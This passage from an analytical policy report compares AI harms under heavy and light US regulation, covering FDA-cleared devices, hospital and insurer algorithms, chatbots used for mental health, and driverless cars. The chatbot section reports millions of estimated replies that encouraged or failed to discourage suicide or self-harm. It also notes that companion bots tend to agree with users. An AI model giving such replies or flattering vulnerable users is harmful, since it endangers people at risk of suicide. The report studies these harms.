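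Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and more than 30 other characteristics, and the effect of clinical evidence on recalls became much weaker. In the raw data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. In the model, a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one. For devices whose documents gave no clear information either way, the hazard ratio was 1.39, meaning a 39% higher rate of recall at any given time, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. The statistical method shrinks weak associations towards zero, which may explain part of the drop.

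The two studies used versions of the same FDA list, so the second is closer to a reanalysis than an independent test. Together they give modest support to the idea that testing before launch prevents failures. The evidence is limited because recalls are not a reliable sign of a bad product. A company can recall a device only after someone notices a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push for hasty launches. Another possible explanation is that large companies tend to have more customers to notice faults.

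### Three devices with patient outcomes

A device may never be recalled and still not benefit patients. Suppose a program marks harmless lumps on scans, as its label describes. Nobody reports it because it has not malfunctioned, but patients may have needless biopsies. Finding such harm requires a study that tracks patient outcomes.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for such studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, only three of which had a main outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Another 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute, and three measured processes such as workflow. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

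The true number of tested devices may be higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device and company names, and collected trial numbers from the FDA's own summary pages. Both searches could easily have missed a trial that a hospital ran after clearance without using the product's commercial name. But even if they missed nine trials for every one they found, about 98% of cleared devices would have no trial of patient outcomes. The researchers also point out that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA receives information that it does not publish.

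The FDA's records can show which devices broke, but not whether patients treated with cleared devices did better than they would have otherwise. This missing evidence matters more than the recall figures for testing the claim that harm concentrates in lightly regulated sectors.

### TruDi and what adverse-event reports can prove

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system would use machine learning to recognise anatomy and calculate the shortest safe path between two points. Reuters found that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before this change. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to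 the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.

Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had sinus surgery in June 2022, alleges that the system misdirected the surgeon and that an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to a clot. Donna Fernihough, who had surgery in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent rushed the software to market and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi, its AI and any injury. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi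 when something went wrong. Both suits were ongoing when Reuters published its findings in February 2026.

Reports rose from 8 to 100, but the two periods differ in length. The yearly count rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three to about 25. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation did not change.

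Other explanations are possible even if usage stayed flat. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and publicity or a lawsuit can prompt people to report events they would once have ignored. Sinus surgery takes place close to major arteries and the brain, so some patients suffer these injuries even when no AI is used. A report that names TruDi may also concern a part of the system that does not use AI. Comparing the number of reports per operation for TruDi and for rival navigation systems that never added AI, over the same years, would address most of these problems.

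MAUDE has similar gaps for other AI devices. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list, and only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed one event and that some of the other reports came from problems displaying data.

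Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither narrative gave reason to think the device was responsible. A microbe-identification system and a blood glucose monitor accounted for 63% of all the reports. Babic and colleagues decline to call these products unsafe, because the database does not record how often people use a device and the products' makers may be more diligent about reporting.

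### Software that escapes device review

In 2016 Congress narrowed the legal definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. One exclusion covers administrative software, including programs that determine eligibility for health benefits or manage the care of whole patient populations. Another covers decision-support software, which gives clinicians advice about a patient. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program escapes device rules under this second exclusion only if it meets four criteria:

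- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result;
- it supports or advises a health professional, as opposed to a patient;
- it lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the program.

Much of what the public knows about hospital and insurer software comes from three cases, all now several years old.

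In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. In the hospital the researchers studied, Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores automatically qualified them for the extra help. Without the disparity, the figure would have been 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

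The program worked as designed, so a rule requiring reports of malfunctions might never have exposed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had the scores, bills and medical records of every patient, including those the program had passed over.

The second case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built it into software used by hundreds of American hospitals, without FDA clearance. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their hospital's patients. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite these figures as an example of how algorithms can perform poorly in practice. Only about one in eight patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

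A missed alert does not always harm a patient, because doctors and nurses recognise many cases themselves. The Michigan team found only 183 of 2,552 sepsis cases (7%) in which the model flagged sepsis and clinicians had been slow to treat it. The study showed that the model added little and gave staff many false alarms, but it did not count deaths caused by the model. Epic disputed the study's conclusions at the time and released a reworked version of the model in 2022.

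The third case is nH Predict, an insurance tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care they should need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, follows the resulting lawsuit in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of nH Predict's projections. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool to guide care planning, not to make coverage decisions.

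The suit against UnitedHealth, filed in November 2023, has survived a major challenge, and the company has had to hand over internal information. No court has found that the program wrongly denied anyone care. Humana faces a similar class action over the same program, and Cigna faces a separate case over a different system.

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Headlines often report the first figure as a "90% error rate". Out of 100,000 denials, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate across all denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among unappealed denials may be well below 90%, but these figures don't show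 how far below.

Figures for all of Medicare Advantage, in which private companies insure older Americans at public expense, give a firmer minimum. Potter reports that these insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so over 300,000 denials were reversed. Some reversals may have resulted from new paperwork rather than a mistake in the original decision, and the total includes decisions made without an algorithm.

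### How the rules have changed

Lokken's care ended before the current Medicare Advantage rules took effect. Since January 2024, insurers in the programme have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where those are fully established, and a suitably qualified professional must review any denial on medical grounds. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use an algorithm to assist a decision but must base the decision on the individual patient. An insurer cannot stop paying for rehabilitation only because an algorithm predicted that the patient would be ready to leave.

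These rules apply to the insurer's decision, not the software. An insurer does not have to prove that a prediction tool is accurate before using it, or report the tool's errors afterwards. The agency can audit and penalise insurers, so one of the three checks partly exists, but nH Predict and similar tools still count as lightly regulated.

The FDA has moved towards lighter rules for decision-support software. It issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that under the 2022 guidance, a program had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid oversight. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the program meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape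 on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate".

Lawyers disagree about how much the revised guidance changes. Arnold & Porter describes major changes in how the FDA interprets the third criterion, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a softer stance within the same overall approach. The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. According to the National Law Review, the agency had defended some of the stricter positions only a year earlier.

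Under the FDA's guidance, a program that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant can now avoid device review, although few medical predictions have higher stakes. A program that predicts future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts can avoid it too, but remains a device if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Software that analyses a scan is also still a device, but software that drafts a summary from the radiologist's written findings can avoid review. Because the FDA draws these lines by urgency and type of data, a developer could avoid review by lengthening the forecast period or having a doctor type in what the scan shows. That would be regulatory arbitrage if done to avoid the rules, although removing an image-reading function can also remove a source of error.

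FDA guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a medical device, because clinicians have little time to check an urgent alarm and tend to over-rely on it. On paper, a product like Epic's sepsis model now falls in the same regulatory category as cleared devices. However, the guidance is not binding, and its effect depends on whether the FDA acts against alarms that hospitals already use without clearance.

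### Fewer harms or better records

| System | FDA review before use | How problems came to light | Main figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices on the FDA's list | Yes, mostly 510(k) | Company reports and recalls | 60 of 950 devices recalled | Patients harmed per use |
| TruDi | Yes | Reports to the FDA, lawsuits, Reuters | At least 100 reports after AI was added | Number of operations, role of the AI |
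| Care-management algorithm | No | Academic audit | Black patients 17.7% of automatic enrolments, against 46.5% without the disparity | Effect on patients' health |
| Epic sepsis model | No | Academic audit | 67% of sepsis cases missed | Patients harmed by the misses |
| nH Predict | No | Journalists and a lawsuit | About 90% of appealed denials reversed, as alleged | Errors among denials that nobody appealed |

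The figures in the table cannot be used to compare harm rates, because some count products and others count patients. A 6.3% recall rate therefore does not show that the devices are safer than a system with a 67% miss rate. The comparison would also be biased, because the three unreviewed systems are well known for having gone wrong, whereas the recall studies cover every AI device on the FDA's list.

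Cleared devices do have an advantage when faults need correcting, because manufacturers can recall them. Lee and colleagues counted recalls covering about 1.8 million units. Quick recalls would reduce harm, but many are slow. Companies had not completed 59.3% of the recalls by the end of the study, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. No public authority was responsible for ordering corrections to the care-management algorithm or the sepsis model. Both developers made changes after outsiders published their results, but a hospital that hadn't heard of the research had no official notice to act on.

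Cleared devices have a less clear advantage in records than the FDA's many reports suggest, because those reports don't include usage figures and so can't be used to calculate rates. The two academic audits did produce rates, since the researchers could see data on every patient, not only reported cases. But each audit covered a single institution, and such audits are possible only when a hospital is willing to open its files. Insurers' files are even harder to obtain, so the best evidence about nH Predict may come from documents that a court forced UnitedHealth to disclose.

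This comparison therefore supports only the narrower claim that device regulation makes failures easier to see and gives someone the power to correct them. Nobody has shown that patients suffer fewer AI harms per use under it. The modest link between clinical testing and recalls suggests that stricter review before launch could reduce failures, and that 510(k) clearance, which does not require such testing, may prevent fewer of them than one would expect from premarket review.

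Sepsis prediction offers the best chance of a direct comparison. In April 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool made by Prenosis through the De Novo route, while many hospitals were using alarms that the agency had never reviewed. Researchers could run both kinds on the same patients and count missed cases, false alarms and delays in treatment. Some of the missing data on devices may also come soon from ECRI, an American non-profit that studies patient safety. It has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). In November 2026 ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part and had given no timetable.

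## Chatbots used for health advice and emotional support

Many Americans now take medical and emotional problems to general chatbots, which, unlike sepsis alarms and insurers' prediction tools, are outside the health system. No health regulator has checked them. Mengesha and colleagues collected surveys of this use. In December 2025, 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier. About 72% of those users had tried ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a health care provider. In another of the surveys, 35% of adults under 50 reported using AI tools at least once a week for mental health support.

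A chatbot's bad reply to a suicidal person can contribute to a death. Whether the FDA regulates the software depends mostly on what its maker intends it for.

### Intended use and the wellness exemption

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The same language model can therefore be part of a device in one product and unregulated in another. The Cures Act excluded administrative software from the definition, along with software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

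The FDA in effect exempts more products through its own policy, last revised in *General Wellness* (2026). A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk. The agency does not plan to examine whether such a product is a device or, if it is, whether it meets the rules on premarket notification, manufacturing quality and failure reports. The FDA says qualifying does not show that a product is safe or effective.

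The FDA's wellness policy covers two kinds of claim. The first kind, such as a claim to promote relaxation or manage stress, mentions no disease. The second may name a chronic condition if experts widely accept that healthy habits help with it. One of the FDA's examples is a claim that software for recording sleep, work and exercise may help people live well with anxiety. The policy does not cover a claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder.

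To count as low-risk, a product must not pierce the skin, be an implant, or use technology that could endanger people without specific controls. A chatbot easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to apply because the FDA's examples are physical hazards, such as lasers and electrical stimulation, while a chatbot can harm a suicidal user through conversation.

The January 2026 revision changed less for chatbots than its publicity suggested. At a town hall for industry, FDA staff said the revision had not changed the policy's basic tenets and that the edits clarified how it treats non-invasive sensors and notifications to users. In mid-2025 the agency had insisted that blood pressure products were devices, but a wristband that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if its readings are validated and its maker avoids medical claims. A wellness product may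 also suggest seeing a doctor about a high heart rate, as long as it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the FDA presented the revision as AI guidance, although the text does not directly address AI or chatbots. The revision affects them indirectly, because a developer could now more easily argue that AI giving lifestyle advice from a wearable's data is also a wellness product. Some companies had already taken that position. According to MedTech Dive, the diabetes company Dexcom added AI-written wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no premarket submission.

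### One conversation under four labels

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they can't sleep, their heart is racing and they dread going to work. The chatbot suggests a breathing exercise and asks what they are afraid will happen. Under the FDA's examples, how this exchange is classified depends on how the company describes the product.

| Company's description | Likely regulatory status |
|---|---|
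| An assistant for any subject | Outside FDA oversight in practice |
| Helps people relax and manage stress | Wellness product |
| Teaches relaxation skills that, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with migraine | Wellness product, despite naming a disease |
| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Medical device |

The product in each row shows the user the same words, which are equally dangerous if wrong. One reason to regulate the last product more strictly is that patients who believe they are receiving treatment may put off seeing a therapist. But users can also believe this about a product that isn't labelled as treatment.

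The FDA does not have to accept a company's description of its product's intended use. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile explain in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, that the agency can also infer intended use from the product's design, how customers use it and how the company distributes it. They apply this to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service draws on records that users upload, and OpenAI states that it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile argue that people will predictably ask it about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish, so diagnosis is part of its intended use unless OpenAI has built in restrictions to prevent this.

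The argument is weakest where it moves from predictable use to intended use. People also type symptoms into search engines, and few lawyers would call a search engine a medical device. Martin and Peile answer that ChatGPT Health, unlike older medical websites, tailors its replies to a person's own records. That answer is more convincing for ChatGPT Health than for ordinary ChatGPT. The FDA has not adopted their reading. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health to All U.S. Users With Apple Health Integration* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the service to all eligible American users in July 2026.

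### Evidence of regulatory arbitrage

The research institute Data & Society makes the most direct accusation. Its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* says that many chatbot developers deliberately present their products as wellness, lifestyle or companionship tools to avoid medical device rules. It also reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools, however they are labeled. The institute's research on how people use chatbots in everyday life is good evidence for the second claim, but much weaker evidence of why a company chose its label.

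Suzanne Levy Friedman, an industry lawyer at the firm Honigman, gave a partly similar account. She told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" until the agency clarifies what it wants. The examples included administrative tools that streamline clinics' work. Companies that build such tools avoid device rules by doing a different job, which is less troubling than selling therapy and calling it something else.

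Ash and Wysa, two chatbots built for mental health support, are closer to that description. Ash's developer, Slingshot AI, told the FDA that the chatbot aims to provide general wellness and does not diagnose or treat anything. Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* accepts this account and argues that such chatbots offer coping skills, mindfulness exercises and reframing techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, without assessing users or prescribing a personal course of treatment. It contrasts them with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that their makers market as treatments for diagnosed conditions and that the FDA regulates as devices.

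Part of Reason's case undermines this distinction. To show what device rules might put at risk, the magazine cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among users of another chatbot, Therabot. A company would normally want to show that kind of result for a treatment. If wellness chatbots have effects of that size, they differ from regulated apps mainly in what their makers claim.

Companies therefore have a clear incentive to avoid FDA regulation by labeling their products as something other than therapy, and some products offer much the same service as therapy without the label. Nobody has shown from a company's internal records that it chose a label for this reason. The accusation is less plausible for ChatGPT, because OpenAI built a general assistant that people then used for emotional support. Such conversations may go unchecked more because the regulatory definition was written for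 single-purpose products than because any company evaded it.

### An insulin app and its uncleared rivals

In June 2026 UpDoc, a small digital health company, announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes app (UpDoc, 2026). The law firm Steptoe reports that the company bills the app as the first cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients.

That claim remains unconfirmed. In September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The agency did clear an UpDoc insulin app in December 2025, but the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions only a "Conversation Service" and no language model. The consultancy Innolitics could not tell whether the June announcement concerned that clearance or a newer one, despite titling its article *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and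 LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the FDA counts the product as a dose calculator and disregards the software that handles the conversation.

The app cleared in December gives its conversational software very little control over the insulin dose. A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings by voice or text, and separate software applies the clinician's rule. Under the FDA-approved plan for future updates, the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. Innolitics therefore sees the main danger in passing information from the conversation to the dosing software. If a language model recorded a glucose reading of 210 as 120, for example, the software could apply the rule correctly and still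 give the wrong dose.

UpDoc obtained the clearance with software tests and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out critical tasks. The FDA's decision summary lists no clinical studies, although Innolitics treats a Stanford team's earlier randomised trial of voice-based insulin management as the origin of the product.

Harm rates for UpDoc's app and ChatGPT Health are hard to compare fairly. Hospitals were only beginning to use UpDoc in mid-2026, and following a doctor's insulin plan is a much narrower task than answering any health question. If the app proves safer, its narrower task may be the reason.

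A mental health product would make a better comparison, but Mengesha and colleagues report that as of May 2026 the FDA had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder. The closest candidate is Limbic's AI voice agent, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Limbic is in an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies skip premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. If Limbic or the FDA publishes those data, researchers could compare how the voice agent and a general chatbot handle suicidal users.

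### Counting bad replies about suicide

The best available harm rate for chatbots comes from Mengesha and colleagues. They applied their method, which separates harm from exposure, to American conversations with AI systems about suicide and self-harm. They asked in how many the system encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
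| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Total harm grew while the harm rate fell by 44%. The paper prints the change in the rate as 3/1.7 = 0.55, which has the division upside down, since 3/1.7 is about 1.8. The rate changes by the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure:

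(4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.56

The estimate of exposure starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were American. To include other products, the number of American users is divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms, which fell from about 75% to about 60% over the period. This gives about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, roughly 51,000 Americans a week had such conversations in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025.

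To estimate harm, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's tests of how successive models handled difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025. The estimated share fell to 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and to 8% from October, after an update.

If the number of users grew steadily between the known dates, these inputs imply that undesired responses rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to about 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December. The December number was slightly below that of January 2024, even though people were having seven times as many of these conversations. The annual totals don't show this fall, because the improvement came too late in 2025 to bring that year's total below the total for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot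 detect a rise and reversal within a period.

The largest assumption is that OpenAI's figures hold for every other product. ChatGPT's share of use was falling, so errors in that assumption matter more in 2025 than in 2024. If other products handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and their rate of undesired responses stayed at 60%, the overall rate would be about 42%, with roughly 5 million undesired responses. The rate would still fall, but by much less than if OpenAI's figures held for every product. Some products may also have started with a rate above or below 60%, which this calculation does not account for. Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personas, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, and such services tend to agree with users where a general assistant might challenge them.

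Other assumptions affect the estimate's level more than its trend. OpenAI's 0.15% describes users worldwide in late 2025, but the estimate uses it for Americans in both years. The estimate also counts one conversation per affected user per week, although some people have many. The response figures come from cases chosen to be hard, so the share of bad replies in ordinary conversations may have been lower. OpenAI had published no figures for models before GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024.

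An undesired response also does not necessarily injure anyone. Some people would have ignored the reply, and others may have been helped by the rest of the conversation. The estimate therefore measures safeguard failures and cannot show how many people died.

Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. When they allowed for error in each input, their simulation gave a 59% probability that exposure had grown while the harm rate fell, a 10% probability that both had grown, and a 32% probability that the data were inconclusive.

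Public databases recorded almost none of this. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, some of which were safety tests or general warnings. Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD monitor, after removing duplicates and general reports.

### Lawsuits, state bans and federal inquiries

Families have sued several chatbot companies over suicides, many of them involving teenagers. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. Settling these lawsuits does not establish whether the chatbot caused a death.

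As of July 2026, a dozen product-liability cases over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms were proceeding together in San Francisco Superior Court, Steptoe reports. More state suits against OpenAI followed in October. Pennsylvania had already sued Character.AI in May for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its bots posed as psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number. That case avoids the FDA's question of intended use because the state objects to the bots' claims about themselves.

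Illinois banned therapy provided by AI in August 2025, and Rhode Island followed in June 2026. How far these bans apply to general chatbots depends on what counts as therapy, so labels may matter here too. An executive order of December 2025 authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, as the Petrie-Flom Center article explains.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots. The agency can use such orders to obtain internal test results and complaints, but the orders do not set a safety standard or require approval before a chatbot is launched.

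The FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The agency describes it as neither guidance nor a change of policy. Lenz (2026) summarises its 26 questions and main ideas in *Regulating a Moving Target*. One idea is to judge risk on two scales, by how independently the AI acts and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A chatbot that only listens and comforts might score low on independence but very high on seriousness.

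Another idea, borrowed from the training of doctors, is to put a model through standard tests of knowledge and safety, then have the company confirm its performance with real patient data, actors playing patients or a clinical study. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it.

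Even strict rules based on the paper would leave out chatbots that are not legally devices. In its reply, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked the FDA to keep excluding them. Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of companions and chatbots, regardless of how companies market them. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In early November, the FDA was still only planning to develop a policy, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

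### Why the replies improved

The FDA did not review ChatGPT, so FDA approval can't explain the improvement in its replies during 2025. The other public actions probably didn't cause the first drop either, because they came too late or were too limited. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, a month before the Federal Trade Commission sent its orders and only days after Illinois passed its ban, which is far too little time to train and test a model.

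Litigation is harder to rule out. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in late August 2025, after the release of GPT-5 but before the October update. OpenAI had also been able to follow the case against Character.AI for most of a year. Its staff may have acted from concern for users, fear of damages or bad publicity, or some mixture, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

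The immediate cause was a company's decision to change its model, which is evidence that harm rates can fall without heavy regulation. The evidence is limited because OpenAI chose the test, ran it and decided to publish the results. As of May 2026, Google had not published even the share of Gemini users who have such conversations. If reporting were compulsory, outsiders could check whether the companies that faced lawsuits improved faster than the others.

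### What users would gain and lose under device rules

Medical device rules would make some support more expensive or remove it. The FDA's annual registration fee is $11,423, according to Reason, and developers would also have to pay for testing and paperwork. OpenAI could easily pay the fee, but a small developer might not be able to afford the whole process. Users would then lose a cheap service that is available at any hour, in a country with too few therapists. In a ten-week study of Ash, 72% of users reported feeling less lonely, but this is weak evidence of benefit because Ash's developers ran the study and users who disliked the app may have left.

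A company might also avoid device rules by refusing to discuss suicide at all. By Mengesha and colleagues' estimate, about 8 million of the 12 million conversations in 2025 received acceptable replies. Blocking all 12 million would have removed twice as many acceptable replies as bad ones. No one has measured whether people would instead have called a crisis line, spoken to a friend or told nobody, so it is unclear whether blocking would have hurt them.

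Review before launch can prevent undesired responses, but it can also delay a model that gives fewer of them. About 5.6 million of the estimated 6.4 million undesired responses over the two years came before August 2025. A regulator that had tested the earlier models on the same hard conversations might have demanded changes before most of those responses occurred. But it would also have had to review GPT-5, and the FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc's much simpler app. If a review had delayed GPT-5 by only two months and users had stayed on the older model, the estimate implies nearly a million more undesired responses.

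## Driverless taxis compared with driver assistance

Federal rules require companies that automate driving in the United States to report serious crashes, whereas OpenAI published its figures on conversations about suicide voluntarily. Police records also show how often human drivers crash on the same streets, so harm rates should be easier to calculate for driving than for chatbots. This section compares robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel and need state permits in California, with driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human watches and needs no such permit.

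### Who counts as the driver

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 2 system can control both steering and speed, but the human driver has to stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some circumstances and can prompt the human to take over. A Level 4 system drives by itself within set areas and conditions, where the people in the car are only passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, calls any system at Level 3 or above an automated driving system.

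California makes much the same distinction. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission must also authorise passenger services. Systems that need constant human control or monitoring are exempt, so Tesla can sell Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which follows a route through city traffic, without a permit.

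The line depends on the human's duties more than on what the software does. A robotaxi and a supervised Tesla may make the same left turn across oncoming traffic, but only the Tesla has someone who is legally responsible for watching it. Supervision also brings its own dangers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that watching a car drive is monotonous, so attention fades, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers.)

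Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority approves either kind of system before launch, and any check at that stage has to come from a state. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine how Tesla had certified the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

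Robotaxis in California face all three checks that define a heavily regulated use. Level 2 driver-assistance systems face all but the first, since their makers must report serious crashes and NHTSA can order recalls. Level 2 systems therefore fall between the heavily and lightly regulated groups, and the rules differ less in this pair than between cleared medical devices and insurers' software.

### What companies have to report

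NHTSA has required crash reports for both kinds of system since 2021. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
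| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |

Companies that break the order risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The 2025 amendment made the order less demanding, although Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that its basic structure did not change. Level 2 manufacturers no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. Before the amendment, robotaxi operators had to report almost any contact that caused even slight damage.

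The new threshold may also explain part of the fall in crash rates that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025, because operators could leave out some minor crashes in the second half of that year.

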